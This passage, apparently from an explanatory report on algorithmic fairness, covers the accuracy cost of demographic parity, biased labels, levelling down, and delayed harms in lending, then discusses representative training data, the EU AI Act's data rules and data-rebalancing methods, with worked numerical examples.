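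As in Lipton and colleagues' analysis of hiring, the most efficient way to equalise the rates is to use a different threshold for each group. With thresholds of 20% and 30%, the judge detains some people with a 21% risk and releases others with a 29% risk. Detaining someone with a 21% risk instead of someone with a 29% risk adds 0.08 expected crimes. The number of expected crimes that parity adds therefore depends on how far apart the thresholds have to be.

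Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this tradeoff using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, from ProPublica's COMPAS data. They trained their own risk model without race as an input. It gave a defendant who reoffended violently a higher risk score than one who did not about 75% of the time. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Applying a single risk threshold to everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so Black defendants were released at 0.73 times the rate of white defendants. The table shows the results of imposing three fairness requirements.

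| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures describe one county in the mid-2010s and one fairly weak model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also count only immediate harms and benefits, and they point out that a court could make its errors less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

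A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores it is applied to. In an example they give, a fifth of Black defendants and a fifth of white defendants would reoffend, and the judge detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The algorithm sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores information that would distinguish between white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the judge detains some Black defendants and no white defendants.

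### Measuring the cost with biased labels

Biased records distort any estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by enforcing parity, because a model that corrects the bias looks less accurate than one that reproduces it. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this on simulated people, whose true labels they knew. They made qualifications independent of group, corrupted some of the labels, and trained ordinary and parity-seeking classifiers on the result. The parity-seeking classifiers were sometimes less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true ones, and their advantage grew as label bias increased.

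The simulation comes close to assuming its conclusion. It makes the groups equally qualified, so equalizing their selection rates will tend to bring those rates closer to the correct ones. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this looks circular, but reply that improvement was not guaranteed, since a classifier that selects people at random also achieves parity. They also ran a version that kept the real difference between groups in the COMPAS data and treated the recorded outcomes as true. In that version, parity reduced accuracy when they added a little label bias and improved it only when they added a lot.

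In another experiment, they made qualified members of the protected group scarce in the training data. Two methods that enforced parity within those data overcompensated and favoured the protected group in the test data. A method that enforced parity on a large unlabelled sample of the population kept the ratio close to 1. Enforcing a fairness measure on skewed data can therefore fail to satisfy it on new data. *How to Be Fair?*, a mathematical analysis that explains these experiments, confirms that minimising such a measure does not always produce the fairest distribution of outcomes.

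*ABCFair* (2024) provides some evidence that doesn't come from simulations. It compares fairness methods on a school-performance data set that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate against the unbiased ones. The methods that appeared to have the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worst on the unbiased ones. This is only one data set, and few others have both kinds of label.

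So the 9% figure from Broward County could be too high, or even have the wrong sign, if the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognise the problem but think it is less serious for violent crime than for minor offences. They cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matched what victims reported and what offenders said about themselves.

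### Four public programmes

Even with labels taken at face value, the cost can be very small. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could reach only some of the people who needed them. One offered mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school fundraising appeals on the website DonorsChoose. (The researchers devised the DonorsChoose programme themselves, using public data.)

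Before any correction, the models missed many more of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Johnson County the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people, and the largest gap in El Salvador was 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates on past data, then tested the thresholds on later data. The share of selected cases that were truly in need changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes, which in Johnson County is at most 5 people out of 500. Presumably most of the people who gained or lost a place had similar scores.

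This result is about equal true positive rates, and doesn't show that equal *selection* rates would have had as small an effect on the share of correct selections. If one group has much greater need, equal selection rates may require thresholds that are further apart. The method also uses group membership openly, which an American employer may be unable to do. The harm from equalising an error rate is not always small, as the 7% increase in crime in Broward County shows, although that increase is hard to compare with a change in the share of correct selections.

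### Less discriminatory algorithms

Sometimes an organisation can narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy by switching to another model, because models with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. A single threshold is the best possible rule only if the scores are the true probabilities given the available features, and real scores only approximate those probabilities.

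In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 500 people in A and 300 in B are qualified. One model's only mistakes are selecting 100 unqualified members of A and rejecting 100 qualified members of B. It selects 600 people from A and 200 from B, for a ratio of 0.33. A second model makes 50 mistakes of each kind in each group, so it selects 500 and 300, for a ratio of 0.60. Both models select 800 people and make 200 mistakes. An employer using the first model could therefore nearly double the ratio by switching to the second, without losing accuracy.

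The better model is a *less discriminatory algorithm*, the software version of the alternative practice that a plaintiff can propose in a disparate impact case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally defines it as an alternative that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. An employer therefore could not satisfy this definition by making the model less accurate for men.

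Such an alternative exists only if the current model falls short of the Pareto frontier, which *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies. The frontier is the set of decision rules that nobody can make fairer without sacrificing some of the decision-maker's goals, or make better at meeting those goals without sacrificing fairness. An employer whose model falls short of it can reduce disparity without sacrificing its goals. Once the model is on the frontier, any further reduction requires a sacrifice of the kind that Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured.

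It is hard to tell whether a given model is on the frontier. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, find that formal definitions run into fundamental problems when there are no held-out data for comparing models. For example, a plaintiff could use the records of past applicants to write a rule that selects only those who turned out well, in whatever proportions the plaintiff liked. The rule would look better than the employer's model on those records but might be useless for next year's applicants.

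Held-out data are finite too, so an apparent improvement may be due to chance. The 2026 paper on algorithmic frontiers therefore offers a statistical test of the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the data are sufficiently inconsistent with it. With a small sample, the existing model will usually pass, which helps the employer.

Somebody also has to search for a less discriminatory model. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), some scholars argue that companies must already do this to avoid liability. But the number of possible models is vast, so others propose limiting the search to what is reasonable in time and resources. A search may also not be enough. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many kinds of model for Johnson County and found significant disparities in all of them before adjustment, so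 choosing the fairest of the accurate models would not have closed the gap there.

### Selecting the wrong people within a group

Even if parity involved no trade-offs, it might not be worth pursuing, because it does not determine which members of a group an organisation should select. Hardt and colleagues noted that an employer can equalise its selection rates by choosing qualified applicants from one group and random applicants from another. Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), had already described three ways in which parity can coexist with blatant unfairness.

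An employer can hire equal shares of a minority and the majority and still choose the wrong people from the minority, even without bad intent. This can happen if the minority's most talented students go into engineering and its less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among finance graduates in both groups. A firm can also interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an auditor but take little care to invite the best ones. Their poor results then seem to justify ignoring the group in future. An advertiser can show an advertisement equally often to two groups, but in one group show it only to people who are unlikely to be interested.

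Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar people similarly. Someone first defines a distance *d* between any two people, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different, based only on what matters for the decision. Their chances of being selected may then differ by no more than *d*, so two applicants at a distance of 0.05 must have chances within five percentage points of each other. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap in selection rates between two groups can be no larger than the average distance the members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. Similar treatment therefore brings groups close to parity when they are much alike, but parity between very different groups requires preferential treatment.

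The distance is hard to define. If biased managers wrote the performance reviews, two equally good workers will look dissimilar in those reviews, and the rule will let an employer treat them differently.

Supporters of parity can reply that they never meant it to be the only requirement. Taking the highest-scoring people in each group achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy, and it rules out random and careless selection. It does not help with the finance graduates, because their employer's scores rank the minority candidates wrongly. That employer needs to learn how to recognize talent in the minority, and equalizing selection rates will not provide that information.

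### Levelling down

Parity also doesn't determine how high the equal rates should be. The engineering company that interviews 300 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women could reach parity by interviewing 100 more women, so that both rates are 50%. It could also reach parity by interviewing 150 fewer men, so that both rates are 25%, which would leave no woman better off.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term *levelling down* for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. In its main example, a program that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can find more of the Black patients' cancers by referring them when the program is unsure, but at some point further referrals would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the only way left to close it is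 to miss more cancers in white patients.

A developer can lower the better-off group's rate without intending to. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion, and accuracy falls least when they reverse the decisions about which the model is least confident. Both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution tends to raise the worse-off group's rate part of the way and lower the better-off group's rate to meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both raised one sex's rate and lowered the other's. A report that gives only the remaining gap does not show this loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite computer vision research by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods for equalising true positive rates lowered the average rate for every group.

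Their remedy is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires each group's rate to reach some floor. With a floor of 50%, the engineering company would have to interview 100 more women, and rejecting men would not help it comply. This usually reduces accuracy more than raising one group's rate and lowering the other's until they match, because the company must reverse decisions about which the model is more confident. Someone must also justify the choice of floor, which parity does not require.

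A floor is less useful when places are limited. If the company can hold only 400 interviews, the only equal rate that fills them all is 40%, or 240 men and 160 women, which moves sixty interviews from men to women. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking away an entrenched advantage can be justified when people compete for something scarce. They also describe an Oregon county that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over same-sex marriage was settled. That levelling down was temporary and put pressure on the state to extend the right. Missing a white patient's cancer does nothing comparable for Black patients. The objection to levelling down therefore counts against enforcing parity with a formula that measures only the gap between groups, and much less against sharing out a fixed number of jobs more evenly.

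### A lending model in which parity does harm

Raising a group's selection rate can also hurt the group, if being selected is risky. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show how with a model of bank lending. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

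75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. Suppose the bank earns one unit when a borrower repays and loses four when a borrower defaults. Its average profit on the loan is

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

which is positive only if ρ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore refuses people with repayment chances between 67% and 80%, although loans would improve their scores on average. Lending to them would help the group. Lending to people below 67% would lower its average score.

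In an invented example of where parity can lead, a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 200 a 70% chance, 200 a 50% chance and 400 a 30% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Repayment chance of the last borrowers added | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
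| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 70% | 30% | −3.75 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 20% of the disadvantaged group. Suppose it also serves a majority of 4,000 people, 70% of whom have a 95% chance of repaying, while the rest are poor risks. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Between 60% and 70%, each additional percentage point adds 10 loans in the disadvantaged group, on which the bank loses 25 units in total, and 40 in the majority, on which it earns 30 in total. The bank therefore raises the share to 70%, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls.

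If the two groups were the same size, the extra majority loans would not cover the losses, and the bank would stop at 40%, which is also the best rate for the disadvantaged group. Parity can therefore help or harm the same people depending on the size of the majority. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity does harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and lending to it at the majority's usual rate would lower its scores.

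They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. In some populations, however, equal opportunity makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule, so it is not always the safer choice.

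The best reply is that the bank may be wrong about who will repay. Suppose, in the example, that it underestimates everyone below the top band by 20 percentage points, so that those it rates at 70%, 50% and 30% really have chances of 90%, 70% and 50%. The bank behaves as before, but lending to 70% of the group now raises the average score by 18.75 points instead of lowering it by 3.75. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally, and say that possible mismeasurement should count in favour of fairness criteria.

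The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not change anyone's score. Parity might do better over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen (2018), who prove in a labour market model that imposing parity temporarily can lead to a lasting equitable outcome. The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are also assumptions, and a credit score is a narrow measure of what a loan does for someone.

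Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct policy of maximising the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, a bank able to give up enough profit would lend to 40% of the group, regardless of how it treated the majority. But this requires knowing how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that does not need a formula for the effect, as long as someone can observe and measure it.

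### Are the measured differences real?

The most familiar objection to parity is that it ignores differences in qualification. The obvious reply is that any measured difference depends on who counted the qualified people and how they did it.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, give the clearest account of this disagreement. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the qualities that a decision-maker cares about, from the *observed space*, which contains the measurements. Intelligence might be in the construct space and a test score in the observed space. As *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains, the purpose is to separate people's beliefs about the world from the policies that follow from those beliefs. Nobody can inspect the construct space directly, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about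 it. There are two main assumptions:

- **What you see is what you get.** The measurements are nearly accurate, so measured differences reflect real ones.
- **We're all equal.** The groups are alike in the construct space, so any difference in the measurements comes from biased measurement or from discrimination.

When the measurements differ between groups, the records cannot be right if the groups are really alike, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. Trusting the records and assuming the groups are alike therefore lead to opposite judgements of the same decisions. In the 500/300 example, an employer that equalises selection rates by choosing 500 people from B makes 200 mistakes if the records are right. If the groups are really alike, it makes 200 mistakes by following the records instead. *Machine learning fairness notions*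 (2020) recommends parity when labels are untrustworthy and calls it misleading when base rates truly differ. The simulations by Wick and colleagues cannot settle whether parity reduces accuracy, because most of them assume that the groups are equal.

The true number of qualified people in B may well lie between the number in the records and the number selected under parity. If 400 members of B are qualified, an employer who follows the records wrongly rejects 100 of them, and one who applies parity selects at least 100 people who are not qualified. Even if the groups are exactly alike, parity gives the employer the right number of people to select from B but doesn't identify which ones are qualified.

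Evidence can help to decide between the assumptions in a particular case, even though the construct space is hidden. Researchers can check arrest records against surveys of crime victims. Medical tests showed that the cost of care was a poor measure of how ill Black patients were. At Duke Power, white employees without diplomas did their jobs well, which was a reason to doubt that diplomas measured ability. A person need not adopt one assumption for every purpose, and could reasonably trust blood tests while distrusting managers' ratings.

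Even perfect measurement of job performance would not settle all of the disagreement, because accurate records can show differences caused by unfair treatment, such as worse schools or a hostile workplace. People who think employers should help to correct this will want more equal selection rates, while those who think the duty belongs to schools or governments will not.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in a 2021 article on European discrimination law that some fairness measures are *bias preserving*. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the term to methods that equalise error rates. These methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct, so a company that has always promoted twice as many men as women could train a model that does the same and report equal error rates for both sexes.

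Wachter and colleagues want developers to choose openly which biases their models should keep, instead of keeping them by default. That seems right for promotions. But calling everything these measures preserve "bias" is loaded, because some recorded differences are real and should affect the decision. Cancer is more common at 70 than at 30, so a screening program that referred equal shares of both age groups would either miss tumours in older people or send many healthy young people for needless scans.

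## What proportional representation in training data means

Proportional representation is the idea that groups should appear in proportion in the records a developer uses to build a model, whereas demographic parity is a requirement on the model's decisions. People who ask for "representative data" may want quite different things, and a proportion means little until someone specifies which population it refers to.

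### Allocation and prevalence

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, define the two quantities involved. A group's *prevalence*, γ, is its share of the population on which the model will be used. Its *allocation*, α, is its share of the training data. If *nₐ* of the *n* training records come from group *a*, then

γₐ = P(*A* = *a*) and αₐ = *nₐ*/*n*

*Proportional representation* means each group's share of the training data (its allocation, αₐ) equals its share of the population (its prevalence, γₐ). *Equal allocation* means every group supplies the same number of records, so with five groups each α is 0.2. At the engineering company, women make up 40% of applicants, so their prevalence is 0.40. If only 1,500 of its 10,000 staff records are women's, their allocation is 0.15, and a set of that size would need 4,000 women's records for proportional representation.

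### Five goals under one name

William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of the term "representative sample" in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies them to AI. One use is praise for the data without evidence. Two others often conflict. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group at its true relative size, or it can cover the population, including something from every relevant part without trying to match the sizes.

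In machine learning, a request for representative data can refer to at least five goals:

- allocation equal to prevalence, which is the miniature
- equal allocation
- a minimum number of records from each group
- coverage of the variation within each group, such as women from every department
- equal shares of favourable labels, so that good reviews are as common among women as among men

The last goal concerns *group-label association*, which is how much more common favourable labels are in one group than in another. The table shows three data sets that the engineering company might use, each with 10,000 records. The minimum is 1,000 records per group.

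| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 6,000 and 4,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 9,500 and 500 |
| Departments the women work in | One | All | All |
| Men and women with good reviews | 50% and 25% | 50% and 25% | 40% and 40% |
| Allocation equal to prevalence? | Yes | No | No |
| Equal allocation? | No | Yes | No |
| Minimum number? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coverage of departments? | No | Yes | Yes |
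| Equal shares of favourable labels? | No | No | Yes |

Only the first data set is proportional, but it would teach the model nothing about women in most of the company's jobs.

Group sizes and labels also vary independently in real data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists both for several data sets common in fairness research. In the Adult census records, 48% of people are married, which is close to equal allocation, but 45% of them have the favourable label, a high income, compared with only 7% of the others. In Folktables, a newer collection of census data, only 11% of people fall outside the "Caucasian" group, but the labels are much closer, with 57% of Caucasians and 50% of the others in work.

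Proportional sampling does not remove an association between group and label. If the company draws men and women at random from its files in the right proportions, the gap between their reviews will be about the same in the sample as in the files. To equalise the labels, it would have to select people partly by their reviews or change the reviews. Doing so might correct label bias or hide a real difference.

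Matching a data set to the population on sex does not make it match on anything else. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this problem to the statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer described one sample chosen by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of a surname, and another that used census figures to match the country's industries and geography. A random draw tends to match the population on every attribute, including those that nobody measured, although any single draw may differ by chance. A developer who adds women's records to old personnel files until they make up 40% of the total has matched only sex and has no such assurance about other attributes.

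### Proportional but too few

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 patient records to train a program to detect a disease. Five ethnic groups make up 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the population, and 5% of each group have the disease. In a proportional data set, the smallest group supplies 100 records, so the data include five cases from that group and 300 from the largest. With equal allocation, each group supplies 2,000 records and 100 cases.

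Five is also only the expected number. If the developer draws the records at random, the smallest group has about a 12% chance of supplying two cases or fewer. Even five cases may not cover the ways the disease appears. If a fifth of the group's cases look unusual, a sample of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including none of them. With 100 cases, that chance is negligible.

Testing is even harder. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, the test data will include about one case from the smallest group, and with one case the measured detection rate can only be 0% or 100%. To get 100 cases from that group while keeping the data proportional, the developer would need 200,000 records.

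Chasalow and Levy point out that people use "representation bias" both for a sample that is out of proportion and for the poor performance that small groups may get even from a proportional one. More proportional sampling fixes the first problem but may not help with the second. For example, a proportional sample of 500 cases of a disease might include only five from the smallest group. Whether five are too few depends on how much the groups have in common. If the disease looks the same in everyone, the model can learn about the smallest group from the other 495 cases. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data, so the most accurate allocation has to be found by testing.

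Equal allocation has its own disadvantages. The largest group's records fall from 6,000 to 2,000, and averages over the data no longer describe the population. As Rolf and colleagues show, a model's overall error rate is the sum of the groups' error rates, each multiplied by the group's prevalence:

overall error = γ₁ × error₁ + γ₂ × error₂ + …

Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of people in the four larger groups and 30% of people in the smallest. Its overall error rate in the population is 5.25%, but it would appear to be 10% in test data with equal numbers from each group. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) therefore says that test data must represent the population on which the system will be used. That gives the correct average, but the average gives little hint that the model is wrong about 30% of the smallest group. The developer can get both the group error rates and the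 overall rate by testing each group separately and weighting the results by each group's share of the population, provided every group has enough test records.

Survey statisticians use the same method. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman helped establish that people can have unequal chances of entering a sample, as long as the statistician knows those chances and can weight the answers accordingly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that used an American survey that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, and weighted the data to match the civilian population. The researchers called the sample representative, although its raw proportions deliberately differed from the population's.

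### Proportional to what?

A bank wants to train a lending program on 10,000 records, and a minority's share depends on whom the bank counts.

| Reference population | Minority's share | Records needed for proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the bank's app | 8% | 800 |
| Last year's loan applicants | 12% | 1,200 |
| Adult residents of the city | 20% | 2,000 |
| Everyone the program will assess once the bank expands | 30% | 3,000 |

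A data set with 1,200 minority records exactly matches the minority's share of the applicants. A data set of the same size would need 800 minority records to match their share of the app's users, and 3,000 to match their share of the people the program will assess.

The last row is the right target by the definition of prevalence, because it describes the people the bank will use the model on. But it is a forecast, and the bank may have no repayment records for people in places where it has never lent. Applicant records are easier to get but, as in disparate impact cases, they leave out people who never applied because they expected to be refused. The figure for residents includes those people, but also many who will never want a loan.

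When a population's distribution is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of it, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The make-up of the training data can also be uncertain. Most pymetrics applicants did not state their race, so the company could not have calculated any racial group's exact share of them.

A reference population also belongs to a particular time. In the 1880s, American life insurers offered Black customers only two-thirds of the standard benefit for the standard price, citing higher mortality among Black Americans in the 1870 census and other data. Chasalow and Levy recount two replies from Black activists and their allies, who won anti-discrimination laws in several northern states. The first was that figures collected so soon after slavery could not be used to predict future mortality. The second was that equal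 treatment was a matter of right, regardless of mortality rates. Newer records could have settled only the first dispute. The second is the same disagreement that divides supporters and critics of equal selection rates when base rates really differ.

### Who draws the categories

The bank must also decide which attributes to match, and the choice can depend on why it is matching them. An attribute may matter because it affects what the model has to learn, as skin colour affects how a cancer looks in a photograph, or because the law protects it, as with religion, even if it has no bearing on the prediction.

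No list of groups to represent is complete. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with "The Congress", a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble a body that represents all of humanity. One delegate might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, or men with red beards. The members eventually find that only the whole world could represent it perfectly.

The people who choose the categories can also leave others out and still call the result representative. In *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd said they had looked for a city as representative as possible of American life. They chose Muncie partly because it had few Black and foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results, including the answers to a question asking schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth.

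Broad categories can hide shortages of particular groups. In two of the data sets that Ceccon and colleagues describe, ethnicity has only two values, "Caucasian" and "Other". If "Other" makes up 11% of both the population and the data, the data set is proportional by that measure even if everyone labeled "Other" in the data comes from the same ethnic group. Broad categories can also hide errors. Suppose a program finds 95% of the cases in a subgroup that supplies nine-tenths of a category's patients, and 50% of the cases in the subgroup that supplies the rest. It finds 90.5% of the cases in the category as a whole, and that figure doesn't show that it misses half the cases in the smaller subgroup.

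As categories get narrower, each soon has few records. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands, and two disability statuses make 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations, or cells. If the developer of the disease program divides 10,000 records equally among them, each cell has 125 records, of which about six are cases of the disease. Getting 100 cases in every cell would take 160,000 records.

Proportional allocation leaves some subgroups with very few records. Suppose the smallest ethnic group has 100 records, half of them for women. If a fifth of those women are in the oldest age band, and 40% of those older women are disabled, the data has only four records for older disabled women in that group and, most likely, no positive cases.

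A developer could instead match each attribute separately, which requires only 13 targets, but the shares of each combination may then be badly wrong. A data set that is half women and half Black could consist entirely of white women and Black men. That is why the *Gender Shades* study of face-analysis programs looked at sex and skin type together. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only one attribute could be balanced at a time because the combinations had too few pictures.

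It probably makes sense to match single attributes by default and to cross them only where there is reason to expect a combination to behave differently. For example, pregnancy affects some women's employment records at certain ages, so an employer has a reason to cross sex with age. The developer still has to decide which attributes to cross before seeing how the model performs, and if the cells are very small, the test results may not reveal a mistake.

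### Being counted and having a say

In politics, "proportional representation" means that parties win seats in proportion to their votes. The political philosopher Hanna Pitkin described a related idea, that representatives stand for others by being sufficiently like them. Chasalow and Levy argue that data can gain authority from these associations. In the 1930s and 1940s, George Gallup promoted his opinion polls as a "sampling referendum" that restored the voice of the common man, although they also served businesses, newspapers and political parties.

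Unlike a member of parliament, who can vote against a law, a person whose record is in a training set cannot vote against the model. The history of American crop statistics shows the difference. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers it had long relationships with and whose judgement about local farming it valued. After their reports proved inaccurate in the 1920s, the department asked farmers only about their own farms, and eventually turned to random samples. Farmers could refuse to answer, but they had no say in whether they were selected. The new figures were more representative of farms, though farmers took less part in producing them.

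Some critics object to treating better data as a form of inclusion, because collecting more records about a group can mean more surveillance of it and can distract from the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. A 2019 workshop on the subject was titled "Please Don't Include Us". Other critics want affected people to help design systems, but a company can invite a few members of a group to meetings, ignore them, and then claim the group's approval. A lawyer from outside the group may also do more to protect its rights than someone who resembles its members.

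This objection is strong against the claim that proportional data give people power, but weaker against the claim that such data help them. A patient with dark skin benefits if a program has learned to recognise cancer on dark skin, whether or not she had any say in its design. If a system helps the police identify suspects, greater accuracy for a group might protect some of its members from false accusations while making the whole group easier to track. Rolf and colleagues themselves describe counting people as an "imperfect proxy of representation".

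### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires representative data for *high-risk* systems, which include those that companies use to screen job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible in view of the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also reflect the place and setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires.

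The Act therefore points to a reference population, the people a system is for, but does not require each group's share of the data to match its share of that population. "Sufficiently" suggests that the data must be good enough for the purpose, which fits a minimum number or coverage at least as well as it fits proportion. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, so the developer with five cases from the smallest group could hardly rely on having sampled proportionally. A provider may meet the standard by combining several data sets, so the engineering company could add women's records from another source. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies the same standards to data sets "including the labels", as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk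 AI Recruitment* (2026).

Providers do not yet have an official way to measure representativeness. A planned European standard, prEN 18284, will define metrics for it, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed the standard as under development in July. The draft guidance the Commission published in May covers only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

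A provider cannot calculate the allocation of an ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of personal data, along with health and religion. Sex and age are not special categories. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet all of these conditions:

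- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
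- The provider records why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

Ordinary data protection law still applies. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. Some of the conditions may be awkward to meet. A provider that has deleted its ethnicity data cannot easily check whether the model remains fair when the population changes, and the ban on access by other parties seems to make an independent audit difficult. It is also unclear how much counts as "strictly necessary". Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, said the European group he convenes was not working on a standard for the permission, partly because that phrase is difficult to standardise.

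Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare, but Article 10 does not. Article 10 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed it because the standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

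## How training data are brought into proportion

A developer whose data contain few members of a group can collect more records, copy or discard existing ones, generate artificial ones, or give some records more weight during training. These methods can change the group's share of the data and the group-label association, which is the gap between groups in how often they receive favourable labels. A method can correct either one without changing the other.

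Suppose an employer has 1,000 past records, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The label is favourable in 400 of A's records and 60 of B's, so the rates of favourable labels are 50% and 30%. If the developer adds three copies of every record from B, B's share of the records rises from 20% to 50%, but still only 30% of its labels are favourable. The developer can instead equalise the two rates, while keeping B's share at 20%, by giving more weight to B's favourable records and less to its unfavourable ones.

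The same thing happens with real records. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, tried both kinds of weights on the Adult census data. These data contain 0.49 women for every man, and women have high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men. Weights designed to equalise group sizes raised the ratio of women to men to 0.98 but left the ratio of high-income rates at 0.36. Weights designed to equalise the labels raised the ratio of high-income rates to 0.97 but didn't change the ratio of women to men.

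The table shows what each method changes. For methods that use weights, a group's share means its share of the total weight.

| Method | Changes a group's share? | Changes the group-label association? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection, or stratified sampling by group | Yes | Not deliberately |
| Weighting by prevalence over allocation | Yes | No |
| Training for the worst-off group | Yes, in effect | Only if groups are defined partly by label |
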